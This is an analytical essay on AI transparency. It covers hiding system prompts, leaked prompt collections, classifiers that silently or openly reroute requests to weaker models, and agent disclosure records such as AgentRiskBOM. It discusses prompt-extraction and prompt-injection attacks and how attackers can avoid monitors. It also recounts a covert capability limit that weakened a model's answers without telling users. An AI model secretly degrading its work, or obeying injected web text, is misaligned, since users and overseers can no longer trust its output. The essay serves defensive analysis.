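Developers still use prompts as safeguards. Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the Claude apps' system prompt made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than with no system prompt. This fits OWASP's advice if the prompt is an extra layer, since SC Media describes the 2026 edition as warning against relying on hidden context as the sole control. In this respect, OWASP's rule is close to Kerckhoffs's principle applied to prompts.

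### The case for hiding prompts anyway

A prompt can be useful to attackers even if it contains no passwords. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, argues that an attacker who learns an assistant's tools, roles and refusal rules can tailor an attack to that assistant instead of using a generic one. Meiri works for Akamai, which is about to sell a detector for this kind of probing, but the argument is sound. An attacker who knows that an office assistant has an email subagent, and what that subagent needs before it will send a message, can avoid many failed attempts.

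Those failed attempts also give the defender a chance to notice the attack. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* recommends limiting how quickly users can send requests, so that the developer has time to detect someone reconstructing the hidden text. Suppose a monitor has a 5% chance of flagging each suspicious request, independently of the others. An attacker who needs 40 requests to learn how the assistant works and attack it has about a 13% chance of escaping notice. An attacker who already has the prompt might need only five, which raises the chance to about 77%.

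The benefit in this example depends on someone acting on the flags. It shrinks if the attacker can spread the requests over many accounts, and it disappears once anyone shares the prompt. Millions of people use the same ChatGPT or Gemini prompt, so the first person to extract it can save everyone else the work, just as hearing about Swire's pit helped the second trespasser. Few outsiders would bother to extract the distributor's prompt or post it online. Secrecy therefore probably does more for a small company's custom agent than for the best-known chatbots, although the small company is less likely to have anyone watching the monitor.

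### How much outsiders can work out

OWASP considers it almost certain that attackers can work out many of a prompt's restrictions by using the application, even if they never see the exact words. Meiri reports research on more than 170 real assistants, in which an assistant might refuse a direct request for sensitive data but still reveal its tools, limits or sources of knowledge. The research supports the view that such leaks happen in practice, but Meiri does not say how many assistants had them, so developers can't use it to estimate how likely a leak is. They also can't use it to estimate how often an outsider could reconstruct how several agents are connected.

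There are also public collections of prompts that people say they have extracted. *System Prompts Leaks* contains what it describes as complete instructions for GPT-5.3 Instant and Gemini 3 Pro, along with prompts for Grok 4.2. A model may leave out part of its prompt or invent a plausible passage, and OpenAI and Google do not publish the originals, so readers have no official text to check for such errors.

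Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, illustrates the difficulty. Willison first relayed a user's report that it had protections against revealing its prompt, then added that its apparent refusals might be a display fault. Another user did get some text out of it, but Willison thought Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search and repeated that instead. He concluded that it was impossible to tell whether the text was Heavy's own prompt.

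Researchers can reliably measure how often prompt extraction succeeds only on systems whose true prompts and structure they already know. Anthropic's published prompts could serve as a partial reference for checking results, provided that the tested model cannot look them up or remember them from training. For a system of several agents, the developer would have to give the researchers the real diagram and every subagent's instructions. An attacker needs less accuracy, because a rough and partly wrong reconstruction may be enough to choose the next attempt. An auditor checking whether the prompt contains a safety rule needs the exact text, so an unverifiable leaked copy is a poor substitute.

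## Switching users to another model, with and without telling them

Someone who has read a product's entire system prompt may still not know which model is answering. The router in the distributor's office assistant chose between models to save money, but developers also send requests to a fallback model when a safeguard classifier flags them. OpenAI and Anthropic both released models with safeguards of this general kind in 2026, and each at first gave some users less than its best model without telling them.

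### GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its Codex coding agent, on 5 February. It was the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, although OpenAI was not certain it had reached that level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists safeguards including "routing some high-risk traffic to a less capable model". This phrase does not specify which model would take over or whether the user would know. A shorter post from the same day, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), warned that automated monitors might affect people doing security work, but did not mention rerouting.

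In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the discussion site Hacker News, a subscriber described working with the model on 12 February until it suddenly slowed and felt different. The subscriber turned on Codex's logs and found GPT-5.2 listed there. Few users would check the logs, and slowness alone is weak evidence of a switch. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user had found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor and wondered whether launch-day traffic was the cause. The same thread quotes OpenAI's plan to notify users of rerouting in every version of Codex.

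*add(core): safety check downgrade warning* (Matin, 2026) added such a notice to the Codex code on 16 February. The notice appears when the server reports a different model from the one the user requested. It explains the switch to GPT-5.2 and links to a page where users can verify their identity. OpenAI's release notes list the change under version 0.102.0 of the command-line program, which came out by 18 February, so these users went nearly two weeks after launch without a notice.

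Some of the first notices were probably wrong. OpenAI's release notes for *Codex* 0.104.0 (18 February 2026) describe a fix for false alarms. The program had been reading the model's name from the body of each response, and the fix made it rely on the header, a separate block of technical information. The Hacker News subscriber's log line also came from the body, so it is weaker evidence than it looked. The subscriber may still have been right, since OpenAI was rerouting people at the time.

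It is also unclear how many users OpenAI flagged by mistake. One forum user complained of "false triggers", and the Hacker News subscriber reported a second switch after verifying their identity, but OpenAI gives no count in its release notes or its post on trusted access. The monitor's design suggests that a count would matter, because the first stage is built to miss very little and the second to reason about the content more carefully.

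Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are dangerous. The first stage catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, so it passes on 990 dangerous requests and 19,980 harmless ones. If the second stage flags 95% of those dangerous requests and 5% of the harmless ones, OpenAI reroutes about 940 dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless ones. The company could truthfully say that it rerouted less than 0.2% of traffic, even though more than half of the rerouted requests were harmless.

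### The announced and the silent limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but with extra safeguards. In its launch post, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer requests flagged for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, or for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Users would be told each time this happened. Anthropic put the share of affected sessions below 5% and acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests.

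The launch post left out a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic described in the model's 319-page system card. It applied to what Anthropic called frontier LLM development, which is work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Anthropic would make Fable 5 itself less effective at these requests, without the user seeing it, rather than switch them to another model. It could do this by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals while it ran, or giving it a small amount of extra training. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original system card passage in full.

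Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Within those organisations, the share of requests affected would be far higher than 0.03%. It would be at least 30% if each sent an average amount of traffic, but they were probably heavier users than that, so the true share would be lower.

The Codex subscriber could find another model's name in a log, but a Fable user would have had no such clue because Fable itself was still giving the weakened answer.

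### Why Anthropic chose silence, and why researchers objected

Anthropic limited this work because it did not want the know-how to speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the least likely to comply.

That explains the limit but not why Anthropic kept it secret. Anthropic gave its reason in a later statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so the developer needs time to make it robust. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives. On this account, the secrecy was also meant to benefit innocent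 users, since fewer would trigger the safeguard.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected some of the hostile reaction. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, pointed out that research on diseases such as Alzheimer's also involves AI.

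Howard and Neyshabur object to the restriction itself, so notifying users would not answer their objections. Willison also wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic had the right to impose the visible restrictions but called the hidden one the damaging part.

A practical objection to secrecy is that users can't report mistakes they can't see. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that Anthropic's earlier classifiers improved because users could see when one had wrongly stopped them and complain. The company could also widen a hidden safeguard without outsiders noticing. The post adds that AI safety researchers could not tell whether their own projects would trigger the limit, and so hesitated to use Fable at all. The policy therefore also affected people whose requests would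 never have triggered it.

Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, one day after the launch, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It told Goldman that users might see more false positives as a result. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* had already had a request moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter thought the work was good and would not have known about the switch without the notice. The case supports Anthropic's prediction about false positives and suggests that users cannot reliably tell which model wrote an answer from its quality.

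The company revised the system card on 11 June. The new version treats frontier AI development like the other flagged areas (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's apps move requests in these areas to an Opus model and tell the user which model answered. The standard programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to reach the model, blocks the request and returns a reason unless the customer has chosen automatic fallback.

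A changelog at the front of the card records the change, which is better than silently replacing the text. But the changelog omits the fact that the first version was hidden from users, and the rewritten section no longer includes the 0.03% estimate, so readers need a copy of the original card to know exactly what Anthropic had planned.

### Scoring a model that sometimes hands over its work

Rerouting also makes test results harder to interpret. Suppose an evaluator gives a strong model 100 equally difficult tasks, and the classifier reroutes ten of them to the fallback model. The strong model solves 80% of the tasks it attempts, and the fallback model solves 50%.

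| How the evaluator counts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model answers everything | 100 × 0.8 | 80% |
| All answers count, whichever model gave them | 90 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.5 | 77% |
| Rerouted tasks count as failures | 90 × 0.8 | 72% |
| Rerouted tasks are left out | 72 ÷ 90 | 80% |

A rival that scored 78% would be ahead on two of these counts and behind on the other two. All four counts are valid. The 77% is what a customer gets with fallback switched on, and the 72% is what a customer gets if the product blocks flagged requests. The 80% is an estimate of the strong model's ability, and leaving out the rerouted tasks gives the right answer only because all the tasks are equally difficult. If the strong model could still solve 80 of the 100 tasks but only four of the ten rerouted ones, it would solve 76 of the other 90, and leaving out the ten would raise its score to 84%.

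An evaluator who didn't know about the rerouting would record 77% as the strong model's own score and could not calculate the alternatives.

*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's evaluators knew about the switching but scored it differently. Artificial Analysis counted every answer, including those from Opus 4.8, which took over on about 8% of tasks. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with fallback and one with refusals counted as failures. Fable's overall score was nearly the same in both, at 75.14% and 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% with fallback to 55.56% without, and its rank fell from second to 94th. A buyer comparing models for a chemistry department could draw opposite conclusions from the two sets of scores.

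On Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks, Fable's safeguards switched about 35% of tasks to Opus 4.8, sometimes partway through. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to separate the two models' work. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the tasks Fable completed alone and 24.0% on the combined set, which suggests that the two groups were similarly difficult and that the switch itself lowered the pass rate.

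These rates are much higher than the 5% of sessions reported in Anthropic's launch post. Both figures can be right, because the tests contain far more science than ordinary traffic does. A laboratory should therefore use its own work to measure how often it will get the weaker model.

Under the original silent safeguard, an evaluator testing Fable on AI engineering would have measured a deliberately weakened model, with no way to identify the affected answers, even by searching the logs. The evaluator could have learned about the safeguard only from the system card.

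### When one subagent falls back

A classifier is more likely to switch the user to another model during a long task. If each request has a 1% chance of triggering a switch, a task with 30 requests has about a 26% chance of at least one. Constellation Research quotes Anthropic as saying that after a switch, its apps keep using Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes back.

A system of several agents can end up using two models at once. Suppose the chemical distributor's assistant runs on Fable 5 with automatic fallback, and a classifier flags the request when its research subagent opens the solvent's safety sheet. The research subagent falls back to another model, while the orchestrator and the email subagent stay on Fable. This could realistically happen, because at launch Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

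If each of the assistant's three parts works correctly 95% of the time on Fable, mistakes are independent, and any mistake spoils the result, the assistant succeeds 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 86% of the time. Every customer email depends on the research subagent, so if its success rate falls to 80% on the weaker model, the assistant's falls to 72%, even though the other two parts haven't changed.

The employee would see a fluent email from the stronger model, perhaps with a delivery date that the weaker model had misread. An engineer investigating the complaint might start with the email subagent and waste a day on it. To prevent this, the scaffold can record which model produced each subagent's result, so that the orchestrator or a person can check the work of any subagent that switched models. The Codex version that added the February warning also added a signal that lets other programs detect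 a switch.

Without automatic fallback, the API would block the research subagent's request, and a badly written orchestrator might carry on without the safety sheet. The reason returned with the refusal is useful only if someone has written code to handle it.

### How much to disclose about rerouting

Disclosing that a product reroutes some requests helps attackers very little, but it helps evaluators and customers a lot because they know to check which model answered. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed the rerouting in their system cards, and Anthropic did so even for the safeguard it hid from individual users. Security therefore doesn't justify Anthropic's omission of the rerouting from a launch post that listed its other safeguards.

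The security argument is stronger against notifying the person whose request has just triggered the classifier. An attacker who receives a notice learns that the attempt failed, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes that automated attacks depend on such feedback. One commenter on the post replied that a well-funded laboratory would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen the model's full ability has little to compare them with. Neither commenter offered test results.

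Swire's reasoning gave some support to silent monitoring of hosted systems. But a monitor that silently passes a conversation to a human reviewer doesn't change the answer, whereas the hidden limit on Fable gave paying customers a worse answer and no chance to object. A false alarm from the monitor does the user no harm, while one that triggers the hidden limit could waste days of the user's work.

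Anthropic's own choices also weaken the case for silence. It told users when it switched models over cybersecurity and biology, where a successful attacker could do the most immediate harm. It could do so because it had spent months on those classifiers, and a reward programme had found no general way to defeat them in over 1,000 hours of outside testing. Silence on AI development mainly saved time. Anthropic could instead have delayed the launch or launched with more false positives, which it accepted within days anyway.

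A developer who still worries about giving attackers immediate feedback could delay the notice. If users learned a week later which answers a weaker model had written, an attacker would have to wait a week between attempts, while an honest researcher could redo the affected work. The delay would suit a long research project better than an agent that sends emails within minutes.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the classifier that detects misuse and its thresholds, because an attacker with a copy could search it for mistakes in private. OpenAI's system card is a public summary of an internal report, and the company left out details that might help attackers.

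Honest users do not need the exact rule if they know roughly what it covers. OpenAI published broad categories that separate ordinary security questions from large-scale scanning and from password theft. Anthropic gave examples of frontier AI development but left the boundary with safety research vague. Both companies could help users more by publishing how often human reviewers find flagged requests harmless, which would reveal nothing about how the classifier works. Anthropic's 5% figure does not show this because it counts correct and mistaken switches together.

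### Later Claude and GPT models

Anthropic still switches users to another model as a safeguard and tells them when it does. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic also moves flagged cybersecurity exchanges from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, but less often than it did with Fable 5. It also describes part of the method, a probe that monitors the model's internal activity on every request. This description does not reveal which patterns trigger the probe.

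OpenAI blocks flagged API requests instead of answering them with a weaker model. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers models up to GPT-6 Cyber, the customer receives a specific error code and may temporarily lose access to the model. Customers can appeal, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may flag legitimate security work. The error code makes blocked requests easy for an evaluator to count. But blocking can be more disruptive than switching to a weaker model, because OpenAI may suspend a whole organisation if its software does not identify individual users.

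These rules apply only to the API. OpenAI says that Codex has different safeguards, so Codex users cannot assume that a flagged request will produce an error. They still depend on the kind of notice that OpenAI added in February.

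## What agent developers publish, and the records proposed for agents

When Codex and Claude Fable 5 came out, users had to read a system card to learn about every kind of hidden limit. A system card is a developer's published report on a model or product, its tests and its safeguards. Most agents have no system card of their own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what the developers of 30 prominent agents had told the public by 31 December 2025. Several groups have proposed standard records that would fill some of the gaps.

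### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates. They kept general-purpose products that could work with little supervision and use tools to change things, and that were either popular or made by an important company. The final list has 12 chat products (including Claude Code), 5 agents that operate a web browser or a device, and 13 enterprise platforms that businesses use to set up their own agents. The chemical distributor's office assistant would belong with the enterprise platforms.

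Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, including price, legal ownership, memory, approval rules and safety tests. They used only public information and ran no experiments. They wrote "none found" where they found no information, and "none" where they could confirm that something was absent. Developers had four weeks to correct the draft entries, but the team received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

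The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). Most of the gaps were in the eight fields per agent on safety and evaluation, where 135 of 240 were empty (56%). Across the other 37 fields per agent, 8% were empty. Developers had usually documented what an agent does and what it costs, but much less often how they had tested it. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents.

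Enterprise platforms had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat products. Enterprise developers tend to treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance certificates, and often leave the customer to add protections against harmful actions. HubSpot, for example, reports that the firm PacketLabs tested the security of its Breeze agents, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. The distributor would therefore have to get most of its safety information directly from the vendor.

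Publishing code and documenting safety were separate choices. The Index lists 23 products as fully closed and 7 with open scaffolds, including Codex, Gemini CLI and the automation tool n8n. But the only agent with an entry in all eight safety fields was Claude Code, whose scaffold was closed. Even its record was limited, because the entry for internal safety evaluations only points to a section on agentic misuse in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which is a model rather than an agent.

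The count of agents with their own system cards is similarly loose. Staufer and colleagues name four: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere in the paper, they count only two dedicated cards, for ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The count of four presumably includes agents that developers cover in reports on other subjects.

The Index covers tools, memory and approval rules, but none of the 45 fields is for subagents, model routing, fallbacks or the system prompt. The distributor could therefore read a complete entry for its assistant and still not know whether the subagent that reads web pages can also send mail.

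### What the Index cannot show

An empty field doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. The developer may have described it only to customers under contract, or withheld it for fear of helping attackers. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed internal evaluations and documents in languages other than English and Mandarin. They also read the documentation of open-source agents but did not analyse the code, so a protection visible only in the code may still count as missing.

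Suppose that developers have run safety tests on 18 of the 30 agents and published results for half of those. The Index would then have results for nine agents and blanks for the other 21, nine of which had also been tested. Seeing a blank would lower the probability that an agent had been tested from 60% to 43%, so a blank is weak evidence of a missing safeguard. One of the eight safety fields is for known incidents, and a blank there may mean that nothing has gone wrong.

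A filled field doesn't prove that a safeguard works, either. The Claude Code entry describes a permission system that requires approval for risky actions. Adversa read leaked code and tested the program, and found that this system could skip a user's list of forbidden commands. The Index team didn't read the leaked code or test the program.

The incident field is weak evidence on whether open or closed scaffolds are safer. Staufer and colleagues list incidents or reported security concerns for eight agents, all of them closed products. But if the eight had been spread at random over the 30 agents, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the seven open agents was among them. The list also includes some of the most popular products, such as ChatGPT, which attract more attackers and more researchers. And it mixes different kinds of event. The entry for Claude Code concerns a spying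 campaign in which attackers used the agent as a tool, which has no bearing on whether a closed scaffold protects its own users.

The Index also covers nothing after 2025. Google has since moved consumers from Gemini CLI, one of the Index's seven open scaffolds, to a closed tool, and OpenAI has launched a new line of agents called dots.

### Inside the ChatGPT agent system card

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is one of the two system cards that Staufer and colleagues count as dedicated to an agent. ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, browses websites, runs code and works with a user's connected accounts. The following table covers the card's introduction and its sections on standard safety tests, product risks and attacks by outside testers.

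| Topic | What OpenAI discloses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A visual browser, a text browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive | The tool descriptions that the model receives |
| Subagents and routing | Nothing: OpenAI presents the product as one model with several tools | Whether the product has subagents or a router |
| Permissions | The agent should ask before a purchase or an email. It pauses on sensitive sites if the user leaves. The terminal can download only images and certain datasets. Memory was off at launch | The full list of actions that need confirmation, the permitted datasets and the blocked websites |
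| Test scaffold | The prompt-injection scores are for the model alone | How the test software ran the model, and scores for the complete product |

Though short, the card lets a reader tell how OpenAI implemented several of the permission rules. The terminal's limits are network restrictions, which should hold whatever text the model produces. The agent's requests for confirmation depend on training, so they can fail. In OpenAI's test, the agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of faults in the test. The figure was 100% for financial transactions and for changes to who can open a document. A company that wanted to guarantee confirmation for ordinary emails would need to add a check in code.

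Some of the evidence is weak. OpenAI tested its agent on eight tasks with a high risk of revealing sensitive data, and the agent passed all eight. An agent that failed 30% of such tasks would still pass eight in a row about 6% of the time, so the result rules out only frequent failures.

OpenAI is franker about its prompt-injection results. In one test, a hostile web page tried to make the agent fetch private data and send it out. The model resisted in 67% of cases, compared with 75% for one version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent. OpenAI published this result along with better scores on easier attacks. It notes that the scores do not cover the monitors, filters and confirmations around the model, so they do not show how often attacks succeed against the whole product that customers use. If those layers stopped 90% of the attacks that get past the model, about 3% of all attacks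 would succeed, but if they stopped only half, more than 16% would.

OpenAI says it lists "some, but not all" of the product's defences, and it omits the details of successful attacks "to avoid providing a roadmap for future attackers". That is a good reason to withhold the attacks and the patterns that the filters look for, but a poor one for withholding an overall attack success rate, which would tell an attacker roughly how hard it is to succeed but not how to do it. OpenAI gives no reason for the missing information about subagents, and readers cannot tell whether there was anything to disclose.

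Later cards include more on attacks that reach a model through its tools. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave separate results for hostile text typed into the chat and hostile text that arrived through tools or outside content. Attacks through tools or outside content succeeded more often. A combined score would have hidden that risk, which is the one that matters most to someone buying an agent.

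OpenAI (2026) covered dots in an appendix to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model that powers them, rather than in a separate card. It added the appendix on 29 September 2026, the day it introduced dots. A companion post, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026), describes each dot's protected workspace, its sign-ins, the rules users can set, and a separate check before it acts. This saves OpenAI from repeating the model's test results. However, to find an agent's safety information, a customer has to know which model the agent uses, and that information could end up in a different document when the model changes.

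### Four kinds of record

Each developer decides what goes into a system card, so two cards can be hard to compare. With a standard record, every developer would answer the same questions. One template for such a record is the bill of materials, a structured list of a product's components. Companies use software bills of materials to check, for instance, whether any of their programs contain a library with a newly discovered flaw. An AI bill of materials also lists models and the data used to develop them.

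*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes another record for agents. Agents already exchange a simpler one, the agent card, under Agent2Agent, a standard that lets agents from different companies work together. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, has drafted *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a guide to what companies should tell investors and the public about AI. All of these are voluntary, unlike the documents that some laws now require.

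| Record | Main contents | Main readers | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI bill of materials | Models, datasets, software frameworks, licences | Companies that build on a model | Researchers have built a tool that generates signed ones during training |
| Agent2Agent agent card | The agent's name, provider, address, skills and login method | Other agents and their programmers | 6 of the Index's 30 agents support the standard |
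| AgentRiskBOM | Tools, permissions, memory, approval rules, logs | Security reviewers, buyers, incident investigators | Its designers filled it in for 13 open-source agents |
| Partnership on AI's recommendations | Board oversight, strategy, risk management, metrics | Investors and other readers of company reports | A draft, still open for comment in late September 2026 |

The main objection to using an AI bill of materials for agents is that it lists components, while much of an agent's risk comes from what it is allowed to do. In the distributor's case, a software bill would list the library that sends email, and an AI bill would list the model that writes it, but neither would include the rule that an employee must approve messages to outsiders. Dutta and Moharir also cite surveys in which people who work with software bills of materials value them but report trouble with tools, trust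 and adoption. An agent version would probably have the same problems.

An agent card has a narrower purpose. The distributor's assistant might read the card of a haulier's agent to learn that the agent can answer questions about deliveries, and to find out which formats it accepts and how to log in. The standard also allows a fuller card for callers who have logged in, so it already separates public from restricted information. But its designers wanted agents to cooperate without revealing their internal workings, and a card need not mention subagents, approval rules or safeguards. The agent's provider writes the card and could dishonestly list skills the agent lacks. Six agents in the Index support the standard, and all are enterprise platforms.

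Partnership on AI's draft covers the company as a whole. The recommendations in its four parts concern matters such as which board members understand AI, how AI affects revenue, how the company decides which risks to tackle first, and how it measures progress. The closest it comes to architecture is a question about where risks concentrate in the supply chain, such as in dependence on a model provider or links to other companies' products. It has no entries for an agent's tools, subagents or permissions.

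That is deliberate. Partnership on AI wants companies to report only material information, meaning information that could reasonably change a reader's decision, and warns that unnecessary detail can bury it. This argument for brevity has nothing to do with security. An investor choosing between two software companies gains little from a diagram of subagents, while the distributor needs one before it connects its mail server. An annex to the draft matches documents to readers and names system cards as a primary source for business customers, regulators, insurers and safety researchers. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues more generally that some readers care about the model, some about the system and some about the company, and that a single report cannot serve them all. Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope counts it as a client,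 but the point applies to agents as much as to companies.

The strongest opposition to special AI reporting predates Partnership on AI's draft. In December 2025, Paul Atkins, chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that existing rules already gave investors what they needed and that regulators should resist writing detailed requirements for each new technology, according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025). The draft largely avoids this objection because it adds no requirements and only explains how to apply existing reporting standards to AI. That also means companies can ignore it. Partnership on AI's *Companies Are Using AI More Than Ever* describes a review of formal reports from 50 of the world's largest companies, which found a need for more consistent and comparable information. This finding supports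 having some guidance but doesn't show that the draft's guidance works.

### How AgentRiskBOM works

AgentRiskBOM comes closest to what an auditor of the office assistant would want, because it records delegated authority, meaning what an agent can read, remember, change and pass on to other agents. Its ten groups of fields cover the agent's identity, models, prompts, tools, memory and data, the software that runs it, its autonomy, its links with other agents, its logs, and the origin of the record itself. Whoever fills it in can mark a field as unknown or not applicable, or refer to another document, such as an AI bill of materials.

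Dutta and Moharir expected that companies would refuse to hand over their prompts, so the record contains a hash of each prompt instead. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a text. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to read a long prompt. A customer who compares this month's record with last month's can therefore see whether a prompt has changed, but not how. xAI's promise to publish its prompts was also supposed to let people check for changes.

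Anyone with the official hash could also use it to check a leaked copy of the prompt, which would help both auditors and thieves. They would hash the copy, and a match would confirm that it was exact.

The record also produces a risk score from six inputs: the agent's autonomy, its most dangerous tool, the sensitivity of its data, its contact with the outside world, how long it remembers things, and weaknesses in its controls, such as missing logs. Dutta and Moharir tried it on 13 open-source agents, which averaged 53.5 out of 100. AutoGPT, which combines high autonomy with powerful tools, scored highest at 71. A second formula with different weights ranked the agents in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, but the two formulas put an agent in the same risk band only 46% of the time. A buyer could use such scores to decide which agent to examine first, but they aren't reliable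 enough to justify rejecting an agent on its band alone.

Two other results are less impressive than they look. Dutta and Moharir listed 16 things a record might cover and found that theirs covered the equivalent of 14, compared with 1.5 for an AI bill of materials. But they chose the list, and most of it consists of the fields they had added. They also made 33 changes to the 13 records, such as removing an approval step or adding a tool, and their comparison program caught all 33. Every change was to a field that the program compares, so it would have missed one only if it had a bug. The test does show that a company could automate this check and run it before each release.

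Dutta and Moharir scored how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident from the evidence each agent keeps in its logs. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, and agents built to search documents averaged 21. The scores depend on the weights the researchers chose, but filling in the record revealed a weakness that a list of models and libraries would not have shown.

The evaluation included nobody outside the project, and all 13 agents had public code, so there is no evidence yet about how a company would fill in the record for a closed product. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the record depends on accurate declarations. A vendor might exaggerate its product's controls or unintentionally describe an outdated version. An accurate record could also help attackers, because it partly lists the agent's weaknesses. If a public record showed that an agent doesn't log the files it opens,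 an attacker would know that opening files leaves no trace. Hiding the prompts does not solve this, and the record needs different versions for different readers.

### A record for the office assistant

The following record for the distributor's office assistant uses AgentRiskBOM's groups in shortened form, with some invented details. "Public" means anyone may read the entry. "Confidential" means only the people named may read it, under a contract. "Withheld" means the entry is left out of the record.

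| Group | Entry | Marking | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Office assistant, version 3.2. Answers questions about orders and writes emails | Public | Anyone who receives its emails may need to report a mistake |
| Models | A router chooses between two named models. Flagged requests go to a third | Public | Test results are useful only if readers know which models they apply to |
| Prompts: hashes | One hash for each of the three agents' prompts, with the date of the last change | Confidential: customers, evaluators | Customers can spot a change. A public hash would let a thief confirm a stolen copy |
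| Prompts: text | The instructions themselves | Confidential: evaluators | Evaluators can check which rules exist only in words. Rivals could copy the text |
| Tools | Web search, reading order files, drafting and sending email | Public | Users can see most of this already |
| Links between agents | The research subagent cannot send mail. The orchestrator passes its results to the email subagent | Confidential: customers, evaluators | Customers can trace where planted text could go. Attackers would learn which route to try |
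| Approval rules | Mail to colleagues: none. Mail to outsiders: an employee approves. Finance attachments: blocked in code | Confidential: the distributor, evaluators | These are one customer's settings, and the public has no use for them |
| Memory | Keeps notes from earlier sessions. Deletion date: unknown | Confidential: customers, evaluators | Customers must know what it stores about their staff |
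| Classifier | Reads all outgoing mail | Public | Its existence is easy to guess, and buyers can ask how well it works |
| Classifier threshold | 0.8 | Confidential: evaluators | An attacker could use it to write messages that just pass |
| Credentials: scope | One mailbox, with permission to send | Confidential: customers, evaluators | It limits the damage that a hijacked agent could do |
| Credentials: password | None recorded | Withheld from everyone | No reader needs it to assess the system |
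| Logs | Emails, approvals and the model behind each result, for 90 days. Blocked attachments: not logged | Confidential: customers, evaluators | Investigators need the logs. The gap would help a patient attacker |

The vendor could not complete this record alone. It knows the models, the prompts and the threshold, but the distributor decides which folders the assistant may open and who approves its emails. Staufer and colleagues describe the same split for HubSpot's Breeze, where neither the platform nor the business customer can see everything the other contributed. A workable record would have one part that the vendor writes once for all its customers and another that each customer adds.

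If the vendor has thousands of customers, it should assume that somebody will publish the links between agents and design them accordingly. The threshold is more likely to stay secret, since only a handful of evaluators would see it.

The distributor could use the two gaps in the record before signing a contract, by asking when the assistant deletes its notes and insisting that it log blocked attachments, which are an early sign that someone has planted an instruction. It could also compare the records for different versions of the product. Suppose the vendor later lets the research subagent send mail so that it can report broken tracking pages to the haulier. The product would look the same to an employee, but the record's entry for links between agents would change. The distributor would then see that text from a hostile web page could leave the company without passing through the email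 subagent.

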